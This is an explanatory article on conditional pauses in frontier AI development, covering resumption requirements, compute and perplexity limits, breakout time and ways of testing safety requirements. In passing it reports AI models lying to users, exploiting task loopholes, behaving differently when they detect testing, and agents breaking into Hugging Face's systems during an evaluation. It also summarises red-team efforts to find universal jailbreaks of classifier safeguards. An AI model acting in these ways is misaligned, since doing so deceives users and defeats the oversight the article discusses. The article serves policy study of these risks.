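# Conditional Pauses in AI Development: Setting the Requirements for Resuming and Estimating How Long They Will Take

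## What a conditional pause is and how it differs from a pause with an end date

A conditional pause is a halt or cap on some part of artificial intelligence (AI) development that ends when developers have met stated requirements. A fixed-term pause ends on a date set in advance, whether or not developers have met any requirements by then. Proposals of either kind usually apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability so far, and exempt smaller models and existing products. Campaigners and researchers have debated both kinds since 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, halted parts of their own work, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits for frontier development.

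The main technical argument for a pause concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A modern model's behaviour emerges from hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts. Engineers do not write the behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that, as a result, nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They add that developers have not solved much easier problems either. Users can still talk current models out of their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. If a superintelligence, meaning AI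 that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, failed in a comparable way, nobody might be able to correct it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues conclude that governments should postpone superintelligence until alignment research has caught up, potentially for decades.

These researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Many people who worry about AI disagree. Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 debate, which Scott Alexander summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, that alignment was going fairly well and that researchers need advanced models to experiment on. If she is right, a pause on new models would also slow the alignment research it is meant to allow time for.

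### The parts of a conditional pause

Anyone drafting a conditional pause has to settle five things. The trigger is the event that starts the pause, such as a treaty's entry into force, an accident or a test result. The limit is a measured level, often an amount of computing power, that developers may not exceed during the pause. The resumption conditions are the requirements developers must meet before anyone raises or removes the limit. The judge decides whether the evidence meets those conditions, and may be the developer itself, a regulator, a council of experts or the signatory governments. The default is what happens if the judge reaches no decision.

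Papers use different terms for the requirements for resuming. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls them "relaxation conditions" and uses "termination condition" for one that ends an agreement permanently. The distinction matters because Finke expects governments to raise a limit in steps. Meeting one condition would then allow one increase in permitted computing power and leave the rest of the agreement in force.

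Drafters can easily forget to specify what happens if the experts judging the evidence disagree. Suppose half of an expert council finds the evidence sufficient and the other half does not. If the limit stays in place until the council agrees, the split prolongs the pause, so anyone who wants the pause to continue only has to prevent agreement. If the limit lapses unless the council renews it, the same split ends the pause, which favors those who want to resume. A drafter who doesn't address deadlock is still choosing one of these outcomes, probably without knowing which.

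A fixed-term pause is much simpler to write than a conditional one. It needs a trigger, a limit and a date, and it ends on that date without anyone having to judge whether conditions have been met.

### The 2023 letter and the debate that followed

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that should make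 systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter did not tie the end of the pause to finished protocols, although that last phrase looks like a resumption condition. The words "at least" set a minimum length but no maximum, so the request comes closest to a fixed-term pause of uncertain length.

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the institute wrote that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help build the political will for them. It also defended the short duration on the grounds that six months would not be long enough for other countries to catch up. It did not estimate how long the safety work would take. As a precedent, the institute chose the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material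 that researchers combine from different sources) before the conference, which then prohibited some experiments and designed rules for doing others safely. Work resumed under those rules, not on a date fixed beforehand, so Asilomar is a better precedent for a conditional pause than for the six-month pause that the institute was defending.

No pause followed. When the six months ran out, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened instead: hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing wide public concern. In the same release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that "no new laws have passed". In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's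 president, said that the letter had made people feel safe to voice their fears, but that the companies were "still going full steam ahead". Developers have since gone far beyond the proposed limit. The institute had suggested training computation as a workable measure of a model's power, and *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

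This history is weak evidence about end dates, because the letter was an unenforceable request and the companies could have ignored one with resumption conditions just as easily. Better objections to the six-month design came from people who broadly agreed that AI was dangerous. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, hosted the *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. According to Alexander, the organizers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

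Participants expected most companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so the pause might not stop any training runs. When it ended, developers would be roughly where they had started, with two new problems. Chips would have kept improving, and companies could use the accumulated hardware all at once, replacing gradual progress with a jump. This build-up of hardware is usually called overhang. Any developer or country that had not paused would also have gained ground on those that had. Alexander did count the extra months for alignment research as a real benefit, though a plain pause does little to make the most of them.

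A researcher at a major AI laboratory, writing anonymously, proposed a conditional pause instead. Regulation would require developers to stop improving a system's capabilities once it reached a certain level of risk, as determined by fairly standardized evaluations with some margin for error. Development could continue only once the developer had shown sufficient evidence that the risk would not arise. In the researcher's example, the risk is an AI system that copies itself and operates without human help, and a model that could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability would trigger the pause.

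The same contributor defended this design partly on its timing, arguing that a pause that begins later gives safety researchers stronger models to study. It should also find more supporters, since more people will agree to stop a system that tests have shown to be dangerous than to stop everything above GPT-4, and nobody has to give up what they are already doing. The contributor conceded that a blanket ban is easier to explain, gives companies less to manipulate and is less likely to start too late.

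In this proposal, evidence determines both when the pause starts and when it ends, but a pause can also have a condition for one and a date for the other. Only the rule for ending the pause determines whether anyone has to show something before development resumes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Plan A is a fixed-term pause because it ends on a set date, even though its start depends on capability. In the forum debate, David Manheim proposed a pause that would start after two years and last until there is a treaty.

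### The 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another, much shorter text with no end date. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of a conditional pause, although a company that cannot meet the requirement may see little difference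 from a ban.

The statement is incomplete as a design, understandably for 30 words. The trigger is immediate and the default is clear, because the prohibition stands until both conditions hold. But the signatories name no test for the level of capability they want prohibited, and they appoint no one to judge whether the conditions have been met. They also don't say how many scientists make a broad consensus or which scientists count. Pollsters can at least measure public buy-in. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports a US poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. However, the institute is a party to the argument, and the poll measures support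 for waiting, whereas a judge would need to know how many people support going ahead.

Legislators have since taken up the idea. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026 and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation in the United States. The science magazine Nautilus noted in November 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

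### What a date gives and what a requirement gives

Finke grades several ways of ending an international agreement that caps the computing power used in training. Accuracy means how well a condition reflects whether the parties have dealt with the risk, and preparedness covers safety research and society's readiness for the effects of AI. The grades are Finke's own qualitative judgements.

| What ends or relaxes the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
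|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without harm from AI systems | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project for developing AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |

An end date is easy to verify, and governments have often used one. It can also buy time while people work out better conditions. But it does not depend on what researchers find. In October 2026, William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen co-authors proposed a ten-year pause. Fithian and Holliday explained to Nautilus that manufacturers would stop producing chips capable of training new models and would make chips that can only run existing ones. If researchers solved alignment in the fourth year, the world would forgo six years of benefits from better AI, unless the parties renegotiated. Training could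 also resume in the eleventh year even if alignment were still unsolved.

A known end date may even add to the danger. Finke points out that developers who are confident governments will not renew the agreement can spend its last years preparing a burst of development, and that everyone with an interest in the renewal knows when to lobby.

Requirements can tie the end of a pause to whether development is safe, which a fixed date does not, but they are less clear than a date. Progress in research is hard to establish beyond dispute, so Finke expects a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Companies will try to satisfy the wording of a requirement whether or not they serve its purpose, and opponents of AI may try to keep the limit in place after development has become safe. Belrose predicted in the forum debate that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue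 with little connection to the state of safety research.

A conditional pause could also become permanent because nobody ever meets the requirement. Matthew Barnett, another participant, listed supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Supporters of a long halt openly accept something close to this risk. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) call for a global moratorium until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they say could take decades of dedicated research. In their view, a requirement that remains unmet is working as intended. Someone who expects large medical or economic gains from AI and thinks the risk is lower will see the same outcome as a failure. Much of the disagreement over dates and requirements depends on whether people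 fear resuming too early more than never resuming.

The length of a pause still matters when its end depends on a requirement. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even while both sides comply, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. A pause that is safe for three years may not be safe for fifteen, and nobody knows at the outset how long a conditional pause will last.

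Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The drafters had mostly planned for states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke still ranks accuracy above the other three properties, assuming that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement would take the danger about as seriously as nuclear war was taken in the 1960s. Yet the agreement Finke recommends begins with a fixed five-year term, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for resuming, because experts do not yet agree on them.

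## Choosing what stops and how the limit is measured

An agreement can leave the conditions for resuming until later, as Finke's does, but it has to specify on its first day which activity stops and what level nobody may exceed. Both choices are difficult because developers can improve a model in several ways, and a rule that blocks one usually leaves the others open.

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next piece in an enormous collection of text. Much of the post-training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The company normally uses the model internally, often for research on its successor, before releasing it to customers.

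### Which activity to stop

Large training runs are the obvious target because they occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and inspectors can look for that activity. But a company barred from starting a new run can still improve an existing model, sometimes greatly, through more post-training, better surrounding software and more computing power for each task. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the surrounding software and the computing power that runs it, and they favor regulating large developers as companies instead of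 regulating individual models.

A halt to reinforcement learning would close much of that route, but pretraining could continue, and each new pretrained model would be more capable than the last. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models behave well. Anthropic, for example, is revising its reinforcement-learning environments to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A halt to all reinforcement learning would therefore stop some safety work too, but exempting safety training would require trusting companies to label their runs honestly.

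Another option lets companies train new models but not use them to build the next ones. The fear is that AI research will otherwise speed itself up until people can no longer follow it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the costs. If slowing down becomes necessary, they recommend that governments specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and then encourage companies past that point to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve its successor. Rules like these let human researchers continue working with older models. They are hard to enforce, because an engineer who asks a new model to fix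 a bug in the training code is already using it to build the next one.

Holding back release is the mildest choice. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats it separately from restrictions on computing power or automated research because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. Withholding a model still keeps it from customers who would misuse it and rivals who would learn from it. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

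The developer can still run the unreleased model, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A hold on release would not have prevented the attack, which Amodei cited as one of two reasons his position had hardened, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such a hold suits a pause meant to prevent misuse by customers, but a pause meant to prevent loss of control also has to cover training and internal use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline technical measures for a coordinated halt that would cover both development and deployment.

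### A cap on training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the easiest limit to check. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, and so knows before starting whether a run will break the rule. But compute alone does not determine how good the resulting model is. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from fewer operations, and each one allows developers to train better models under the same cap.

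Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap *C* allows effective compute of *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, the factor after five years is 3^5 = 243, so a developer who stays exactly at the cap can train a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute with the original methods. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

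| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 × the cap | 3.4 × the cap | 7.6 × the cap |
| 2 times | 2 × the cap | 8 × the cap | 32 × the cap |
| 3 times | 3 × the cap | 27 × the cap | 243 × the cap |

To hold effective compute steady in the last case, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A cap that started at 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, would fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years. By then it would bind many organizations that could never have afforded a run as large as GPT-4's, and inspectors would have to find far smaller clusters. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that criteria such as training compute may quickly go out of date and may be difficult for a regulator to update.

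The pause would change the rate of discovery. Some methods can be shown to work only in large runs, which the cap forbids, so discovery might slow down. AI systems that help with research might speed it up. A cap on each run also lets researchers run any number of small experiments. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), objects that a pause on training strong models lets better methods accumulate, and that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole them. He would limit AI research as a whole, preferably through caps on compute. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research would slow the small experiments too, but inspectors would have to monitor everything the company runs.

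Mild caps on compute achieve little. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that loses half its compute falls back about a third of a step.

### Tested capabilities and breakout time

Drafters can instead base the limit on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Capability tests track the danger more closely than compute does, and they detect improvements from any stage of development. But developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and by then the model may already be over the limit. Drafters therefore need to set the limit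 some margin below the dangerous level.

A September 2026 proposal measures that margin in time, borrowing from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement permitted some uranium enrichment but aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have a chance to notice a violation and respond. That interval is called the breakout time. For AI, it is the time a skilled team with ample resources would need to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it can carry out AI research with full autonomy or help people mount biological attacks. It calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The aim is to secure one year, enough for slow institutions to react, but the requirement is longer because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

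Breakout time shrinks faster than one might expect as the limit rises, because a stronger AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich more. Suppose a team needs two years to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system and then one year to cover the rest. A limit at 60% gives a breakout time of three years, and a limit at 80% gives only one. A team with fewer chips takes longer, so negotiators could permit a stronger model in exchange for a lower cap on the chips any one organization may hold.

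The authority in charge could also lower the limit if somebody publishes a more efficient training method, since that would bring the best permitted model closer to danger. It could then order companies to delete the weights of models above the new limit. This would address the problem that a fixed compute cap becomes less effective as training gets more efficient, but it would be very difficult politically. The proposal forecast full self-improvement within one to two years at the current pace, and therefore leaned towards destroying the weights of several existing models, including GPT-6. Nobody could do this to models that anyone can download, which the proposal estimated were six to eight months behind the leading ones.

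A breakout time is a forecast. Experts would have to guess how fast a hidden team could work, with no past case to check the guess against. Breakout time gives drafters a good reason to choose one limit over another, but the rule companies must follow still needs a quantity that somebody can measure, such as chips or test scores. Inspectors in Iran, for example, could count centrifuges and weigh uranium.

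### OpenAI's proposal to use log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested such a quantity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average error of these predictions. For a text of *N* tokens it is

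L = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(actual next token),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. The text has to be new to the model, since otherwise memory would improve the score. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains.

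Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later methods mostly draw them out, so a measure of pretraining should remain informative after today's benchmarks become too easy. The table below gives his figures. The middle column converts them into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

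| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

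Pachocki worries most about AI systems doing research on pretraining. When OpenAI began using a model at about 0.76 to work on open mathematical problems, the model solved one question after another that OpenAI's staff had long thought about. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He also expects current alignment audits to work less well as models improve, and models to recognize more often that they are being trained or tested.

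He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. This is a conditional pause at each limit, though Pachocki does not use the term.

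The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* observes that he names neither the first limit nor when it might take effect. He expects new abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that window as the limit. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, added in *People must remain in control of the future* that the requirements for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they still did not say what the limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

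Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not capture improvements made outside pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because every text is partly unpredictable.

OpenAI's history shows how serious it is to leave out post-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure would constrain OpenAI more today, but it might stop doing so if progress shifted back to post-training.

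Because the floor, the lowest possible score, is unknown, a drafter who spaces successive limits evenly cannot tell whether each step allows the same gain in ability. If the floor were 0.60, GPT-3.5 would have had 0.39 of avoidable error and GPT-4 0.31, a cut of about a fifth. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is also a drop of 0.08, but it would halve the avoidable error, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor were 0.30, that second fall would remove only about a sixth of the avoidable error.

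### Reactions and the problem of tokens

Most early responses welcomed OpenAI's openness. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and asked other companies to publish their figures. Amodei described it as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. Another METR employee, speaking personally under the name Tenobrus, thought perplexity was a much better metric than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency.

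Sceptics doubted that the scores mean as much as Pachocki thinks. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz finds that unlikely, but notes that a lower score and better mathematics could go together simply because everything about the models improves over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because the score alone does not show how dangerous the next step will be.

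Stein-Perlman thinks perplexity is easy to game because a company could deliberately worsen its model's score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, although a company willing to sabotage its score on a particular dataset could do so easily. They agree that limiting pretraining alone is not enough, and Manheim would begin by stopping all training until developers agree on rules.

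Manheim himself notes that log-perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, because it is an average per token and they divide text into tokens differently. A laboratory that cuts the same text into more tokens spreads the total error over more of them, which lowers the average without improving the predictions. Manheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

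Suppose Laboratory A's model has an average prediction error of 0.80 per token, and its tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English text). Laboratory B's model has an average error of 0.66 per token, and its tokens average 3 bytes. On a text of 1,200 bytes, A's model predicts 300 tokens with a total error of 300 × 0.80 = 240, or 0.20 per byte, while B's predicts 400 tokens with a total error of 400 × 0.66 = 264, or 0.22 per byte. A's model is better, but a rule that stops laboratories once their model's error falls below 0.70 per token would stop B and let A continue.

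Several OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by bytes removes the distortion, which supports their second point. Part of Manheim's complaint is that it is unfair for people who want a common rule in good faith to leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can compare the two scores because both companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its text. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that other laboratories might need to report bits per byte on different test sets. A score per byte would still favor a company whose training data happened to resemble the test. OpenAI can hardly give its private code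 to every competitor, so a common limit would need a text that a neutral body keeps secret from all of them.

Perplexity would be most useful as an early warning within a broader limit. Engineers can track it during pretraining, before there is a finished system to test, and it reflects gains from better methods, which a compute cap misses. Tests of the finished system would still be needed to detect capabilities added by post-training. OpenAI also proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

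### Which safety research continues

A pause meant to give alignment research time has to leave researchers something to work on. Drafters can exempt research by purpose, so that safety teams may do things other teams may not. For example, Mynavi News reports that in Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait, a new model may assist with safety and security research during the wait once the company has found it safe for internal use. But much alignment work also makes models more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably is good for both safety and sales, and a company under a pause has a strong incentive to emphasize the safety benefit.

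Drafters can instead exempt all research on models below the limit. Anyone may study, test and retrain these models for any purpose, but building a stronger one is banned, even for safety. Judges would find this rule easier to apply because they would not have to assess motives. Researchers could still study how models work internally, try to provoke bad behaviour and experiment with new monitors, but they could not learn from systems above the limit.

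Nora Belrose objected to that restriction in the 2023 debate. In her view, alignment improves through feedback, as researchers train a model, see where it goes wrong, change the method and try again. During a pause, they might spend years perfecting methods on permitted systems, then find after it ends that the methods fail on more capable ones.

One reply to Belrose's argument is that researchers still have much to learn from the models they already have. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in September 2026, though he was not answering Belrose. The Indian Express also quotes his view that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. That supports a short delay better than one of several decades. Amodei also has a commercial interest in continued development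 and is not calling for a halt.

The objection was also stronger when Belrose made it, because a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4. A pause now would leave them with models that carry out cyberattacks and solve open mathematical problems.

Feedback helps only if researchers can recognize a failure when it happens. If models increasingly notice when they are being tested, as Pachocki expects, a stronger model may behave well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere, and researchers would draw the wrong conclusion about it. Until monitoring improves, each new generation of models could provide more examples of behaviour but less reliable information about what it means.

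Some failures may still appear only in systems above the limit, and nobody can rule this out by studying systems below it. A drafter who takes Belrose's argument seriously can raise the limit in small steps, with a period of study after each one, so that researchers get stronger models without a large jump. Researchers would still be running each new model before they knew whether their methods worked on it.

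## Writing requirements that can be tested

Someone has to check a requirement before an authority raises the limit, whether in small steps or all at once. Nearly every proposal for a pause aims to ensure that developers can build advanced AI safely. Nobody can test whether that goal has been met, because it does not specify which harms count, what would prevent them or how much evidence is enough.

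A drafter can turn the goal into a requirement in four steps. The first is to name one harm, such as someone without scientific training using a model to make a chemical weapon. The second is to name what would prevent it, such as safeguards that keep the model from giving detailed, correct instructions. The third is to describe an observation that would show the safeguards work, for example that skilled people who are paid if they succeed try to extract the instructions and fail. The fourth is to set a pass mark, such as no complete set of answers to ten test questions in 3,000 hours of attempts.

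The claim gets narrower at every step. The named harm leaves out engineered viruses and AI systems that act on their own. The hired attackers stand in for real ones, who may have more time or skill. The pass mark depends partly on what a test costs. A developer who meets the requirement has therefore shown much less than the original goal called for. Writing the steps down still helps, because a critic can point to the one that fails.

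A model could meet the requirement in this example by refusing every question about chemistry, or because it is too weak to know the answers. To rule out these trivial passes, the drafter also has to set a minimum level of capability and a limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Finke's four standards

Finke proposes four standards for judging a resumption condition. The most important is accuracy, or how well the condition reflects the real risk. The second is verifiability, which means that it should be clear what counts as meeting the condition and that the evidence must be of a kind all signatories trust. The condition should also preserve sovereignty by leaving each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, because a government without one is more likely to cheat. Finally, the condition should have precedent, because states have more confidence in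 arrangements that have worked before.

Finke grades seven kinds of condition against these standards. Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, and no kind graded high for verifiability gets more than medium for accuracy.

Beyond the four kinds compared earlier, three leave the decision to the signatory governments.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
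|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition, so that ending the agreement takes everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal by one government after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Unanimous consent is fair evidence that the danger has fallen, but one government could keep the agreement in force after the danger has passed. Finke's text rates the precedent for this arrangement as low, although the table lists it as medium. Withdrawal clauses are common in arms control, as are disputes over them. Many states still do not accept that North Korea validly left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke cannot grade the accuracy of conditions that nobody has written yet, but still recommends this route, with a deadline.

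Accuracy and verifiability conflict because governments want to know what future, stronger systems will do, while inspectors can only observe systems that exist now. Experts disagree about how to infer one from the other. For example, a requirement based on incident counts is fairly easy to check, because courts and insurers already know how to measure damage. But the models in use during a pause are below the limit, so a year without serious harm is weak evidence about stronger models. Finke adds that someone who wants the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

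At the other extreme, governments could ask a council of experts how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years, with the agreement and without it. The answer would bear directly on the decision, but no available observation could show that the council was right, and a government that cares more about mass unemployment than extinction might reject the question. Finke's alternative is to have experts judge solutions to specific problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. This is somewhat less accurate, since solving every problem on the list might not make AI safe.

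### Mathematical guarantees

The most ambitious candidate milestone is a proof that a system meets a safety requirement. Such a proof could rule out a harmful output or put an upper bound on its probability. Finke takes a 2023 agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative of this approach. Researchers would first extract the model's learned algorithms from its weights. They would then state the safety requirement formally and attach a proof that the extracted program satisfies it, so that a computer could check the proof before running the program. David Dalrymple and colleagues surveyed related approaches in 2024.

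A condition based on this work would require the whole method to succeed for a class of AI systems that provides a good part of the economic benefit of unrestricted systems. Without the economic requirement, a developer could meet the condition by proving something about a toy system.

Checking a proof is mechanical, so rival governments would not have to trust the developer or each other. The hard part is writing the statement to be proved. A programmer can define alphabetical order exactly, but to prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, researchers would need a formal definition of "help" and a mathematical description of the people and laboratories involved. A developer under pressure could prove an easier statement, such as that the model never prints any of 500 forbidden phrases. That proof would be valid but would show almost nothing about whether the model could help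 someone build a weapon.

The agenda is far from ready for use in an agreement. Its first step is to extract the full algorithm of a frontier model, which researchers can't yet do. Finke also notes that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as out of reach.

### Resistance to paid attackers

Anthropic has run a test similar to the one in the chemical-weapons example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put filters around a model to screen both the requests and the answers. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. A universal jailbreak is a method of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

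The researchers estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model's answers, nobody got answers to more than six. The filters in this test refused far more requests than later versions did, so they achieved this result partly by being strict enough to block ordinary users' requests too. One report at first looked like a full success, but an engineering fault had let text through for a short while after the filter flagged it. This is a good reason to test the installed system as well as the filter.

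Later results were less reassuring. According to Finke, several outsiders who attacked a system in an open challenge got through every test question within five days. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked a later implementation of the two-filter design and found four jailbreaks that worked on all the target questions, producing answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

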